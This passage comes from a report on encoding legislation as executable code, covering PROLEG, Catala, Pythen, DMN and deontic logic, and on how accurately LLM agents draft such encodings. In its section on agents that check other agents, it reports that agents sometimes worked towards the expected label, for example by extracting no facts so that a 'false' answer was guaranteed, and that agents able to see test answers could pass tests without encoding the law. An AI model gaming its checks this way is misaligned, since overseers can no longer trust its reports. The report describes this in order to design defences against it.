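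PROLEG handles facts according to a theory that Japanese judges developed for civil trials. According to *KRAG Framework for Enhancing LLMs in the Legal Domain* (2024), PROLEG can record that a party alleged a fact, that a party provided evidence for it, that the judge found it plausible, or that the other side admitted it.

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Satoh's *PROLEG* gives the example of Alice, a minor, who buys real estate from Bob and later rescinds the contract. The agreement supports Alice's claim to the property, and the rescission defeats it. But Bob had threatened Alice into rescinding because he wanted to sell to somebody else at a higher price. The threat defeats the rescission, so Alice can demand the property, but she would lose if she couldn't prove the threat.

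Satoh's rule base has about 2,500 rules, mostly on contract law. Law graduates checked them against multiple-choice questions from 14 years of Japanese bar exams. PROLEG covers only the last stage of a judgment, so people still have to decide what happened and which legal terms describe it. It is no more expressive than Prolog, since each exception E translates into an extra condition, `not E`. Its benefit is that a reader can see which facts are exceptions.

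Pythen is a newer framework for writing similar rules in Python. Each rule has a conclusion, a list of conditions, a setting that requires ALL or ANY of them, and a list of exceptions. The program checks the exceptions first, then the conditions, and treats anything it can't derive as false. *PYTHEN* (Nguyen and Satoh, 2026) compares the framework with PROLEG using a rule that makes a contract voidable if a person was a minor or mentally incapable, unless the contract was for necessities. Pythen expresses this in one rule, while PROLEG needs two rules and an exception.

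The Pythen version is easier to read, but it omits the PROLEG rules' requirement that the minor be a party to the contract. The Pythen rule contains only the word `minor`, so whoever enters the facts has to remember that the age of a witness doesn't count.

### Conflicts and gaps in Catala

Statutes usually state a general rule before its exceptions, which sometimes come several pages later. Programmers tend to test special cases first and leave the general case for last. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a language designed to let coders keep the order of the statute. For section 121, the coder first sets the cap at $250,000, then adds the $500,000 cap for qualifying married couples as an exception.

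For each definition, Catala looks at the exceptions, a condition and a value, and there are four possible outcomes:

- If two or more exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict.
- If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its value.
- If no exception applies and the condition is true, the program uses the general value.
- If no exception applies and the condition is false, the result is empty.

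If a coder forgot to label the $500,000 cap as an exception, the program would start normally but stop with an error at the first couple who qualified, because two caps would apply and neither would have priority. A Python program would typically use whichever value it assigned last instead.

*Closing the Loop* (2026), which extends Catala, interprets these outcomes legally, treating a value as a definite conclusion, a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute, and an empty result as a gap. This interpretation often overlooks coding errors. Merigoux et al. say a conflict can point to a programmer's mistake as well as a flaw in the law, and the same is true of an empty result.

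Catala also reveals some gaps and hides others, depending on whether the coder writes the rule as an amount or as a yes-or-no condition. In the heating example, a household with an income of €25,000 that pays for its own heating gets an empty result instead of Python's automatic 0, so the coder has to add a default of €0 deliberately. If the coder had written the rule as a yes-or-no condition for eligibility, the gap would be hidden, because Catala's conditions are false by default.

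Catala can detect a conflict only between rules the coder has written, so it won't detect a second reading that the coder never encoded. For example, under another part of section 121, a couple who sell early because of a job move get a reduced exemption, based on "whichever is applicable" of two limits. In one case, a husband had lived in the house for years and his wife for only one. The couple could claim either $500,000 or $375,000, depending on how that phrase is read.

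*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes how the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky encoded this provision with two tools. Catala required her to decide in advance which rule had priority. She used Z3, a solver, to encode both readings and search for families whose results differed. IRS regulations have since adopted the lower figure. Catala is better for running a rule once somebody has chosen a reading, while the solver helps show that a choice is needed.

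### Duties that people can break

The heating allowance rule is a calculation, but many legal rules set out what people must or may do. People can break such rules, and the law often specifies the consequences. Suppose an agency must decide each application within 30 days and must pay interest if it is late. A program that assumes every decision arrives on time cannot sensibly handle a late one.

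Treating a duty as an ordinary rule can even reverse its effect. Section 40(5) of the British Nationality Act prohibits the Secretary of State from depriving people of citizenship unless satisfied that their keeping it would harm the public good. Kowalski considered encoding this as "if the Secretary of State deprives somebody of citizenship, then the Secretary of State is satisfied." Given any case of deprivation, the program would conclude that the Secretary of State had met the requirement, so it could never detect a violation.

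Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligations and permissions. Its simplest version, Standard Deontic Logic, handles broken duties badly and gives counterintuitive results on most benchmark examples, according to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023). Defeasible deontic logic is a later version that also allows exceptions. A coder could write the agency's duties like this, with `[O]` marking an obligation:

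```
application                =>  [O] decide_in_30_days
not decide_in_30_days      =>  [O] pay_interest
```

The arrow `=>` means the conclusion follows unless there is evidence to the contrary. Coders can also write strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeaters, which block a conclusion without proving its opposite. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) notes that a program can compute the conclusions in linear time, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the rule set.

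If the code records both an agency's duty to decide on time and its duty to pay interest when late, a compliance program can distinguish an agency that decided on time, one that was late and paid interest, and one that was late and paid nothing. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, notes that a breach followed by the required compensation is still legally acceptable, though less desirable than no breach. He argues that temporal logic, which describes how events follow one another, may be unsuitable for representing such norms.

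The formal language Pythen has no separate marker for duties. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used it to formalize the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*. They caution that "true" may mean only that a person has a right, whether or not the company respected it. A benefits calculator can usually do without deontic logic, which represents duties and permissions explicitly, but a system that monitors companies probably needs it unless its programmers code the same distinctions themselves.

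### Decision tables

Many organisations write rules as tables in a format called Decision Model and Notation (DMN). Each row lists some conditions and an output. *Tackling the DMN Challenges with cDMN* (2020) describes such tables as generally quite readable for experts in the subject. Here is the heating allowance in the order of the statute, where a dash means that any value will do:

| Income | Oldest member | Heating in rent | Allowance |
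|---|---|---|---|
| below €20,000 | 65 or older | – | €300 |
| – | – | yes | €0 |

A poor pensioner whose rent includes heating matches both rows. The result depends on the table's "hit policy", a setting that is easy to overlook. Under the "first" policy, the program uses the upper row and pays €300, so the exception never affects anybody who qualifies under the general rule. Under "priority", the program pays nothing if the coder has ranked €0 above €300. The "unique" policy doesn't allow overlapping rows, so the coder would have to write "no" in the third column of the upper row.

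According to *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016), the default hit policy is "unique". *Semantic DMN* (2018) notes that the DMN standard describes "first" as bad practice. A table can also be incomplete, and this one has no row for a high-income household that pays for its own heating. A legal reviewer therefore needs to check the rows, the hit policy and whether any combinations are missing.

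### Matching the code to the statute

A Catala file contains the text of the law, with each paragraph followed directly by its code. This arrangement is an example of structural correspondence. A lawyer can compare each paragraph with its code, and when the legislature amends a paragraph, the coder knows where to start.

The code never corresponds completely to the legal text. Before encoding the first sentence of section 121, Merigoux and colleagues had to define time periods and types of tax return, and decide that two years of ownership meant 730 days. A paragraph that treats spouses "as if" they were unmarried required a separate calculation for each spouse.

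Other languages can require the coder to split a provision across several rules. To make section 40(5) of the British Nationality Act run in Prolog, Kowalski's method deletes it as a separate rule and adds its content to the rules for subsections (1) and (3). The program gives the right results, but no line of code corresponds to subsection (5). If Parliament repealed it, someone would have to find and remove both additions. Kowalski acknowledged that the original form stated the law more naturally.

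The law also changes over time, so an encoding needs versions. Some languages attach dates to values. In Rules Foundation's *RAC (Rules as Code)*, a coder can write that a tax rate is 20% from 2024 and 22% from 2025, then run the program for a chosen date.

An encoding may need transitional provisions as well as the text in force on the relevant date. In 2015, South Korea changed the test for which firms count as small or medium-sized. A provision at the end of the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, compared encodings with listed companies' statements in their annual reports. Adding this transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. The reports show how companies applied the law, which may differ from how a court would.

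A program that applied only the 2015 test would wrongly exclude some of these firms in 2017. Labelling each value with a date wouldn't fix this, because the program also needs a record of whether the firm qualified under the old test. Bae notes the opposite problem with US income tax. The IRS publishes the amounts for each tax year in the previous autumn, so a program that always uses the latest document will apply next year's amounts too early.

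### GDPR Article 6 in PROLEG

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) tested how well a language model could encode this article, using a customised version of ChatGPT-5 and one fixed prompt for each provision. The model was instructed to find related articles and recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation), combine them into a detailed rule, restate it in if-then form and write a program. Legal experts and PROLEG specialists then reviewed the results.

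The group asked models for Prolog first and then converted it to PROLEG, because models are trained on more Prolog. This could change the legal meaning, because in the conversion that Satoh describes, a negated condition in Prolog becomes an exception in PROLEG. If a model used `not` only as a convenient way to write a condition, the conversion could therefore move the burden of proof to the other party.

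In a test case, the finished program correctly found that a bank could not lawfully keep using a customer's data for marketing after the customer withdrew consent. But the reviewers found problems, some of them structural, in the rules the model had drafted. For consent, the model included the requirements that it be freely given and that people can withdraw it, but left out the requirement of clear language. It also added the GDPR's general principles to the rule on contracts, although they apply to all processing.

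Other problems changed the law's content. The GDPR allows processing before a contract if the person concerned asks for it, but one of the model's rules dropped the request. Another rule mentioned an "EU legal mandate", which isn't in the source text. The model also limited "vital interest" to life and physical integrity. The reviewers considered this too narrow because property might count, but that criticism is debatable, since recital 46 refers to interests essential for life.

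The most revealing error concerned consent that a company demands in exchange for a service. According to the reviewers, greater pressure strengthens the argument that the consent wasn't free, but other factors matter too. The model wrote that such consent is never free. PROLEG may have contributed to this mistake, because its conditions either hold or don't, so they can't represent a factor that counts to some degree. A rule in Pythen or Catala would have the same limitation unless the coder left the question to a person.

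The study describes kinds of error but doesn't count them. It tested one model setup on one article and didn't compare PROLEG with another language, so it can't show whether Python would have produced more or fewer errors.

### Legal languages or Python?

People who favour specialised languages argue that lawyers can read them. Thomas Gorissen makes this case for L4, a language from the company Legalese, in *Why have a rules-as-code programming language now that AI solved coding?* He claims that AI has made rules easy to write, so the main difficulty is now checking them, and that regulators and compliance officers can't check Python. L4 has built-in terms for duties, deadlines and the consequences of a breach.

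Gorissen is promoting his company's product and reports no test in which lawyers caught more errors reading L4 than reading Python. A language can reject a deadline that isn't a valid date, but it will accept the wrong date, so he goes too far in claiming that a model can keep correcting its work because "the language does not let it lie". Catala has somewhat better support, since lawyers helped design its wording and said that its long keywords made it easier to read, but their part in the design means they are not neutral judges.

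Python's main advantage is that models have seen far more of it and of its libraries and testing tools. Pythen cites this ecosystem as a reason for choosing Python. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) had to build a training set of statutes paired with Catala code before they could fine-tune models to write it. A model may therefore produce a better first draft in Python, while a lawyer may find it easier to spot the remaining mistakes in Catala. Researchers could test which effect is larger by hiding the same errors in Python, Catala and a decision table and asking lawyers to look for them.

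An agency's lawyers could review rules in Catala while its systems run them in Python, because Catala programs can be translated automatically into Python and other languages. This seems the strongest option for rules that mainly calculate amounts and have many exceptions, provided the agency has people who can maintain Catala. The case is weaker for other areas of law, and Catala's developers urge caution in their introductory book about automating anything beyond taxes and social benefits.

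## How AI agents write the encoding, and how accurate they are

A language model can now write the first draft of the rules in whichever programming language a project chooses. An AI agent, or a group of agents, also has to collect the legal text, divide it into pieces, decide which facts the program needs as input, run the draft, look for faults and revise. Most published experiments tested only some of these steps, so their accuracy figures apply only to those steps.

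### The steps, and what each can lose

Suppose an agency asks an AI agent to encode the heating allowance. The agent first gathers the sources. If it finds the original provision but misses the later exception for tenants whose rent includes heating, its program can wrongly pay those tenants €300 even if the agent does everything else correctly.

The format of official sources makes such misses easy. The Georgetown team, whose work the Digital Government Hub published, had to download Georgia's food assistance manual as separate PDFs and merge them. California's Medicaid plan included scanned pages where someone had crossed out revoked policy in pen. Software that extracts text from such a scan may include the revoked policy without showing that it was crossed out.

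Next the agent splits the text, because models tend to overlook details in long passages. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) used an Australian telecommunications code in which a single article could fill four or five pages. But splitting separates provisions that depend on each other. If the agent encodes the heating rule and its exception in different sessions, it may call the same fact `heating_in_rent` in one and `rent_covers_heating` in the other. The computer then treats them as unrelated facts, so the exception never applies.

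The agent then chooses the program's inputs and outputs, which are the facts it will ask for and the results it can return. This step settles some interpretive choices and hides others. If the inputs leave out rent, no rule can use it. If an input is named only `income`, whoever fills in the form must decide whether that means before or after tax.

The agent then drafts the rules, and it can drop a condition or confuse "and" with "or". Running the draft exposes errors that crash the program, such as a rule that uses a fact the program never collected, but it exposes a wrong income limit only if somebody has supplied the right answer for a test household.

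Finally, a second agent may compare the draft with the legal text and list faults for the first agent to correct. A correction can break something that was right. An agent with information about the second agent's criteria or the tests' expected results can also satisfy them without encoding the law correctly.

### GPT-4o and food assistance rules

The Digital Government Hub experiments with GPT-4o are now mainly of historical interest, but they show separately how well the model could find facts in a manual and how well it could turn those facts into logic.

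To test fact-finding, the Georgetown team wrote a template of common eligibility rules with blank values, such as the income limit for each household size. They used a template because the answers otherwise changed too much with the wording of the prompt. From its training alone, GPT-4o got none of the income and asset limits right for Georgia, Pennsylvania or Texas, although it did well on rules that are the same nationwide. When the team added passages retrieved from official documents, the model filled in almost every category correctly.

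One of the remaining errors concerned how long a Georgia household stays certified for benefits. The team's database lacked the relevant text, and GPT-4o put a wrong value in the rules instead of leaving the field blank.

Writing the logic went worse. The team asked for a Python program to determine whether a food assistance applicant in Georgia has to register for work. They supplied a hand-checked excerpt containing every rule the model needed, and tried three approaches:

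- With a short prompt, GPT-4o wrote a rule for 16- and 17-year-olds that depended on their school status, but the program never asked for it and crashed.
- With a detailed prompt that set out eight tasks, including listing the inputs and covering edge cases, the program was more consistent and its output partly correct.
- In the third approach, the model summarised the policy, turned the summary into pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and turned that into Python. The result did not run.

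The third approach lost detail at every stage. The summary included the requirement that people aged 51 to 59 register but omitted the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The pseudocode exempted every caretaker, regardless of whom they cared for. The Python code used "head of household" without defining it.

An agent that ran its own code would probably have caught the two crashes. Running the code would not have exposed the error in the caretaker rule, because the program wrongly exempts people who have to register but doesn't crash. Each stage worked from the previous stage's output, so a detail missing from the summary was unlikely to be recovered. Later systems can avoid this by giving every agent the original text.

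The team judged the programs by hand on one small task and noted that they had no test cases written by policy experts. Their ranking of the three approaches is therefore tentative, and it might change with an agent that can test and revise its code.

### Scoring code by its resemblance to expert code

A larger study needs a way to score hundreds of encodings, and the easiest is to compare them with code that people have already written. Lorenzo and colleagues did this for Catala. They collected 591 French legal provisions on subjects such as housing benefits, family allowances and inheritance, each paired with its human-written code. They used 416 for training, 86 for validation and 89 for the final test.

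The model received the text of one provision and the Catala declarations needed to encode it, including variable names and types. People had therefore already gathered the sources, split the text and defined most of the interface.

Catala is rare enough that GPT-4.1 could barely write it unaided. Only 2% of its answers followed the language's grammar. With 16 similar provisions and their code in the prompt, the share rose to 89%. Some smaller models did slightly better after training on the 416 examples, as the test scores show:

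| Measure | What it checks | GPT-4.1 with 16 examples | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | Whether the code follows Catala's grammar | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| ChrF | Shared short strings of characters | 70.3% | 77.3% |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning, as a language model estimates it | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Tree edit distance | Changes needed to turn one code structure into the other (lower is better) | 43.2% | 39.7% |
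| CodeBLEU | A mix of shared words, structure and flow of values | 52.2% | 61.2% |

None of these measures involves running the code on a case. In one test, a model lost points for ending a rule's validity "on or before 30 April 2023" where the human had written "before 1 May 2023", although the two mean the same thing. In another, from housing benefits, the model's rule applied for three months too long, to the end of December 2023 instead of stopping on 1 October, although its text was nearly identical to the human version.

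Splitting contributed to errors like these. In several samples, the dates in the human code did not appear in the provision the model received, so it could only guess. An agent able to search for the relevant decree might have found the dates.

Other errors were plain misreadings. In one case, the model omitted an exception introduced by *sauf* ("except") and added a date condition that had no basis in the text.

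Lorenzo and colleagues left execution tests for later work because the few existing tests for this code cover whole programs rather than single provisions. They write that models often produce valid code that would be usable in production after moderate edits. The scores don't support that claim, because nobody measured how often the code calculated the right amount. It is more plausible that, as they also suggest, the drafts could help the lawyer-programmer pairs who write Catala.

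Horner and colleagues judged meaning more directly. They had several models translate 22 short passages on complaint handling from the Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic. They then asked six questions about the results: did they cover the whole passage, was each rule valid, was its meaning right, did it correctly distinguish duties from permissions, did its conditions fit, and were its names clear and consistent? They halved the score of any incomplete translation.

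They also compared the output with a reference encoding of 52 rules. In the best settings, the models reproduced 36 of them (69%) with both the conditions and the consequence correct. OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules to get those 36 matches, while a version of GPT-4o trained on other parts of the code wrote 45. Every label for a duty, permission or prohibition was correct in this comparison, so the models mostly had difficulty identifying the rules and their conditions.

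Some of the mismatches came from errors in the reference encoding. One clause requires a phone company to explain its internal priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timeframe for handling a complaint and to customers who ask for urgent treatment. The human encoders had covered only the first group, so models that covered both lost points.

Splitting caused trouble here too. Under one clause, a company may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models encoded "has complied with clause (c)" as a named fact but never used that name when they encoded clause (c) itself, so the program could not establish compliance.

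Horner and colleagues tried to fix such problems by giving the model a list of all the earlier names, but the model then used them in the wrong places. When they gave it every passage at once, it merged rules that needed to stay separate. Using one model to choose the names and another to write the rules produced worse results than the best single-prompt runs. They propose reconciling names and references in a separate pass afterwards, but they haven't tested this yet.

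### Running the drafts: Dutch permits

The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit to build or operate something. The website uses decision models, sets of linked decision tables based on the Environment and Planning Act. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) used 95 of them to test how well GPT-5.1 could produce such models from the legal text. Fifty determine which rules apply to an activity, such as whether it requires a permit or only a notification to the authorities. The other 45 check whether a notification or permit application meets the submission requirements.

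Graus prepared four kinds of prompt, all containing the relevant legal articles and one example of a finished model. Some also contained labels marking who does what to whom in the text, a list of the required inputs and outputs, or both. GPT-5.1 produced five drafts of each model for each kind of prompt, 1,900 in all. Graus switched off GPT-5.1's reasoning mode and did not let it run or revise its drafts, so the study measures only the drafting step.

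Graus scored each draft from 0 to 1 on how closely its layout matched the official model. Drafts built with a list of inputs and outputs could be compared directly, so Graus also ran those and counted how often they gave the official result.

| Added to the legal text | Similarity, which rules apply | Similarity, requirements met | Same result, which rules apply | Same result, requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
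| Nothing | 0.315 | 0.356 | – | – |
| Labels | 0.320 | 0.430 | – | – |
| Inputs and outputs | 0.433 | 0.549 | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| Both | 0.432 | 0.551 | 42.6% | 60.4% |

Specifying the inputs and outputs raised similarity by 37% for the first type of model and 54% for the second. When they weren't specified, GPT-5.1 created about 1.5 times as many inputs as the official models have, which on a public website would mean asking people unnecessary questions. Part of the improvement probably comes from having the right number of inputs, which in itself makes a draft more similar to the original.

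The list also came from the finished official model, so experts had already decided which facts matter. Graus argues that an expert would do this work anyway, and recommends that people define the inputs and outputs while a language model drafts the logic between them. This seems sensible, and it also means that a person considers some of the interpretive choices before any code exists.

The drafts did much worse when they were run. Graus could test 58 of the models by trying the possible combinations of inputs, 13,080 cases in total. Averaged over the models, the drafts agreed with the official version in 51% of cases, or 53% with the labels as well. Agreement was 60% for models of the second type, but these answer yes or no, so that is not far above random guessing. For the first type, the disagreement was partly due to the official models, because 17 of the 24 tested contained a placeholder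 and always gave the same result. Without those 17, agreement for this type rose to 57%.

Accuracy varied widely around this average. For 19 of the 58 models, at least one of the five drafts matched the official version in every case, and for 29, at least one matched in 90% or more of cases. GPT-5.1 could write a good version of about half the models, but not reliably. Graus identified the best drafts by comparing them with the official models. An agency encoding a new law would have no official model, so it couldn't pick the best draft this way.

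#### A wind turbine

One of the official models determines whether somebody who plans a wind turbine has to notify the authorities. It asks four yes-or-no questions, and the duty applies only to this combination of answers:

```python
must_notify = (generates_electricity and rotor_over_2m
               and not in_large_wind_farm and not in_north_sea)
```

A large wind farm here means one with three or more turbines. In the official model, each question has its own table, which feeds into a final table that combines the answers. The similarity score depends only on whether each box in this layout is an input, a decision or an output and on how the boxes connect, not on the rules in the tables.

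Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The following invented drafts all have the same layout as the official model and would score a perfect 1 for similarity:

| Rule in the final table | Agreement with the official model |
|---|---|
| Same rule | 16 of 16 |
| `not` missing before `in_north_sea` | 14 of 16 |
| `or` in place of every `and` | 2 of 16 |

The second draft also shows a weakness in measuring accuracy by counting combinations. It agrees with the official model on 88% of them, yet it is wrong about every turbine that has the duty to notify. It removes the duty from the owners of those turbines and imposes it on owners of similar turbines in the North Sea instead. Graus acknowledges that the test gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones.

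Graus found a real case of this mismatch in a related model, which checks whether a notification about turbine noise meets the submission requirements. One draft had eight decision tables against the official eleven and scored 0.85 for similarity, but it matched the official model's result in only 30% of cases. More generally, 36% of the drafts with a similarity of at least 0.5 agreed with the official model in fewer than half the cases.

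Conversely, a draft for alarm installation permits scored only 0.37 for similarity, with two decision tables instead of nine, but matched the official result in every test. It ignored two yes-or-no questions for which the official model checks only that the applicant has given an answer. Graus considers this a valid simplification because "yes" and "no" have the same effect. But if an applicant left one of the questions blank, the official model would treat the requirements as unmet, while the draft's result would not change. The simplification is therefore safe only if the website already requires applicants to answer.

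Drafts were poorer when the legal text had longer sentences. For models that determine which rules apply, average similarity fell from 0.56 for the texts with the shortest sentences to 0.22 for those with the longest. Many cross-references also lowered similarity for these models, but had almost no effect for models that check submission requirements.

The study compares the drafts with the government's models, which could also misread the law. It also gives little idea of what a current agent can do. GPT-5.1 is the newest model in any of these studies, and stronger ones had replaced it by late 2026. An agent that can reason, test its draft and correct it should do better than a single attempt with reasoning switched off. Graus has published the data and code needed to measure how much better, which is still unknown.

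### Agents that check other agents

For their work on the GDPR, Nguyen and colleagues built a system with a drafting agent and four verifiers. Given an article of the regulation, the drafter invents a situation that ends in a yes-or-no legal question, writes the rule in Pythen and lists the relevant facts. An ordinary program applies the rule to the facts. The verifiers then each give a score from 0 to 100 for one aspect of the work:

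- whether the situation is realistic and relevant to the article
- whether the rule is in the correct format
- whether the answer follows from the rule and the facts
- whether the rule and the reasoning match the law

If the average score is below 70, the drafter receives the verifiers' comments and tries again. The researchers chose this pass mark as a practical compromise that would leave small errors for human reviewers.

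An average can hide a serious legal error, because three of the four scores don't measure whether the rule matches the law. A sample with three perfect scores and a legal score of 0 averages 75 and passes. If the other three scores are 90, any legal score above 10 is enough to pass. A separate minimum for the legal score would stop such samples, but it wouldn't help when the legal verifier missed the error. That could easily happen if the verifier runs on the same language model as the drafter and misreads the law in the same way.

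From the 400 samples that passed, human reviewers chose 120 that seemed unambiguous, sorted them into good and bad cases, and sent them to a legal expert for a second review. The 120 were not chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Each of the six reviewers also saw different samples, so their agreement can't be measured.

The agents did well when a right depends on a short list of conditions. Under Article 20, for example, people can ask a company for a copy of their data to take to a competitor if the company processes it automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract. Several other kinds of norm still needed people:

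- absolute rights, which the agents sometimes weighed against other interests although the law doesn't allow it
- narrow exceptions, which they applied too widely
- duties that somebody breaks by failing to act, because the agents often didn't record the missing action as a fact
- rules that depend on who is acting and for what purpose

One invented case shows how an encoded exception can cover more than it should. A manufacturer hires an outside health service to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets the health service process medical data for this purpose. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for workers' anxiety scores and details of their medication. The agents had encoded the health programme as a single activity, so the exception for the health service also covered the personnel department, and the code wrongly approved the request.

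In another case, the agents made an identity check one of the conditions for having the right to a copy of one's data. If the check was incomplete, the program concluded that the person had no right to the copy. Legally, the person has the right even without the check, and the company may check their identity before sending the copy.

The agents could also get the facts wrong even when the rule was correct. One question was whether a company could lawfully start using a pre-ticked consent box, which the GDPR forbids. The agents listed facts about the company's existing design, in which customers ticked the box themselves, instead of the proposed one.

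Nguyen and colleagues also found that agents sometimes worked towards the expected answer. When a sample's label was "false", the agent that extracted facts sometimes listed none, so the rule could not produce "true" and the answer matched the label whatever the rule contained.

PolicyEngine (2025), a project that builds software models of tax and benefit systems, tries to prevent this by limiting what each agent can see. One agent collects official documents. A second uses them to write test cases with expected results, without seeing the code. A third writes the rules as code from the same documents, without seeing the expected results. Only a reviewer sees everything, after both have finished.

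For the heating allowance, this would stop the rule writer from noticing that a test household should receive €0 and adding a special case for it. The rule writer would have to work out the result from the provision.

PolicyEngine instructs agents to read the legal code first and treat it as the authority on what to implement. The reviewer compares individual values with the cited source. In one PolicyEngine example, the reviewer reports a deduction that is $200 in the regulation but $198 in the software, and gives the page number. Such checks work well for amounts and dates because the correct value appears in the text.

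The separation doesn't help when both agents make the same mistake. If the document collector misses the exception for rents that include heating, the test writer and the rule writer will both leave it out, and the tests will pass. Both agents can also choose the same reading of an ambiguous sentence. ChatGPT gave the Polish drink-driving article the same reading in all ten runs, so two isolated agents using that model would probably both have chosen it and missed the alternative.

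*StatsClaw* (Qin and Xu, 2026) uses a similar barrier for statistical software. A planning agent gives separate instructions to the agents that write, simulate and test a method, and none of them can see the others' instructions. Statisticians have an advantage because they can generate artificial data from values they chose and check whether the program recovers those values. A test writer working from a statute has to interpret it to get the expected result.

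PolicyEngine promises "unprecedented accuracy" on its project page but gives no figures there. Researchers could measure the effect of the barrier fairly easily by having agents encode the same provisions with and without it, then comparing both versions with results worked out by experts.

According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Rule Atlas* entry, the Axiom Foundation, a non-profit, publishes its encodings online with the source documents and validation results needed to check them. Each encoding is a single file with the text of the statute, the amounts and the formulas. The files are written in RAC, a language that Rules Foundation also presents as part of its own project.

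A plan by Rules Foundation (2026) describes three stages of checking for RAC encodings: automated tests, then "oracle" checks (comparison with a trusted source of answers), and finally review by language models. Tax specialists and lawyers at government agencies would also compare the encodings with official interpretations. The first assumption the plan lists for testing is that agencies will share those interpretations.

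## Errors that run without warning

A compiler checks a program against the rules of its programming language, and Python makes similar checks while a program runs. If an AI agent writes the income limit for the heating allowance as `income < "20000"`, Python stops with an error because it can't compare a number with a piece of text. But if the agent writes the wrong limit, as in `income < 25000`, the program runs without an error, because the correct limit is in the provision, which Python doesn't check.

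An error message also helps an agent repair its code, since it usually identifies the faulty line. *CrypFormBench* (2026), a test of language models on formal descriptions of cryptographic schemes, found that models could reliably fix errors the compiler reported. They had much more trouble fixing code that compiled but violated its intended properties, even when the prompt included the intended logic.

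Mathematicians who use models to write formal theorems have the same problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem that passed every check but one, even though its assumptions contradicted each other. Such a theorem is true only because no case satisfies its assumptions. A legal equivalent would be an allowance for households whose oldest member is both over 65 and under 18, for which the code would run without error but never pay anyone.

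### Seven common errors

The table shows seven errors in code for the heating allowance, which a household loses if its rent includes heating. For two of the examples, suppose also that applicants must send in a lease or a utility bill, and that the agency checks their identity before paying.

| Error | Faithful code | Unfaithful code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | `income < 20000 and oldest >= 65` | `income < 20000` | Pays poor households with no older member |
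| Exception too wide | `not heating_in_rent` | `not is_tenant` | Excludes tenants who pay for their own heating |
| "And" for "or" | `lease or utility_bill` | `lease and utility_bill` | Rejects applicants with only one document |
| Reversed negation | `not heating_in_rent` | `heating_in_rent` | Pays only the households the exception excludes |
| Procedural safeguard as a condition | `entitled = poor and over_65` | `entitled = poor and over_65 and id_checked` | Denies that a household has a right to the money until somebody checks its identity |
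| Wrong date or period | `income_last_year < 20000` | `income_this_year < 20000` | Pays some new pensioners a year early |
| Unstated assumption added | `oldest >= 65` | `oldest >= 65 and is_retired` | Excludes people who still work at 70 |

Studies of AI-written encodings have found all seven of these errors. The GDPR agents, for instance, applied a medical exception to a personnel department and made an identity check a condition of having a right. In the French housing benefits code, a model kept a rule in force three months too long.

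Sometimes an encoding omits a whole rule. Horner and colleagues give the example of an Australian clause that lets phone companies close complaints only in certain cases. One encoding includes each permission but omits the ban on closing a complaint in any other case, so a compliance program using it could never report a company for closing complaints too early.

*Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which used language models to turn policy documents into rules, reports that its system repeatedly dropped or softened qualifiers. The system also gave rules the wrong scope when the limiting words were in another passage, and it blurred the differences between "may", "should" and "shall".

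A correct result can hide an error in how a program handles negation. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of sensitive data, such as health records, unless an exception applies. Nguyen and colleagues found that their agents had encoded "no exception applies" as eight separate negative facts, including `no_vital_interests_basis`, and required all eight. The program reached the correct answer because the agents had also listed all eight facts. If one were missing, the program couldn't conclude that no exception applied, and the ban might not take effect, even though nobody had proved that one did.

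The same agents added an assumption in a case about an online pharmacy. A customer ordered an asthma inhaler and left the box for marketing emails unticked. The agents' facts about the marketing emails included `necessary_for_contract_performance` and `necessary_for_legal_obligation`, which are true of filling a prescription but not of advertising. The list still passed the verifier agents' review.

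A coder has to settle what a word like "income" means, so adding something to the text isn't always a mistake. An added assumption is dangerous when nobody records it, because a reviewer will then take it for part of the law.

### How much readers of contracts assume

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examined how often ordinary readings of contracts depend on unstated assumptions, using ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a statement, with a label for whether the passage supports the statement (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

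The original labels reflect how people normally interpret contracts. Wang's group relabelled 400 examples under a stricter, logical definition. A passage supports a statement only if the statement cannot be false when the passage is true, and contradicts it only if the two cannot both be true. All other cases are neutral.

The stricter definition changed 109 of the 400 labels, or 27%. Of these, 71 went from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Another 18 went from neutral to one of the other labels, and two switched between entailment and contradiction.

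One contract, for example, lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Most readers would conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Under the strict definition that doesn't follow, because the contract might not state the purpose of the disclosure. A programmer who encoded the usual reading would be adding the assumption that it does.

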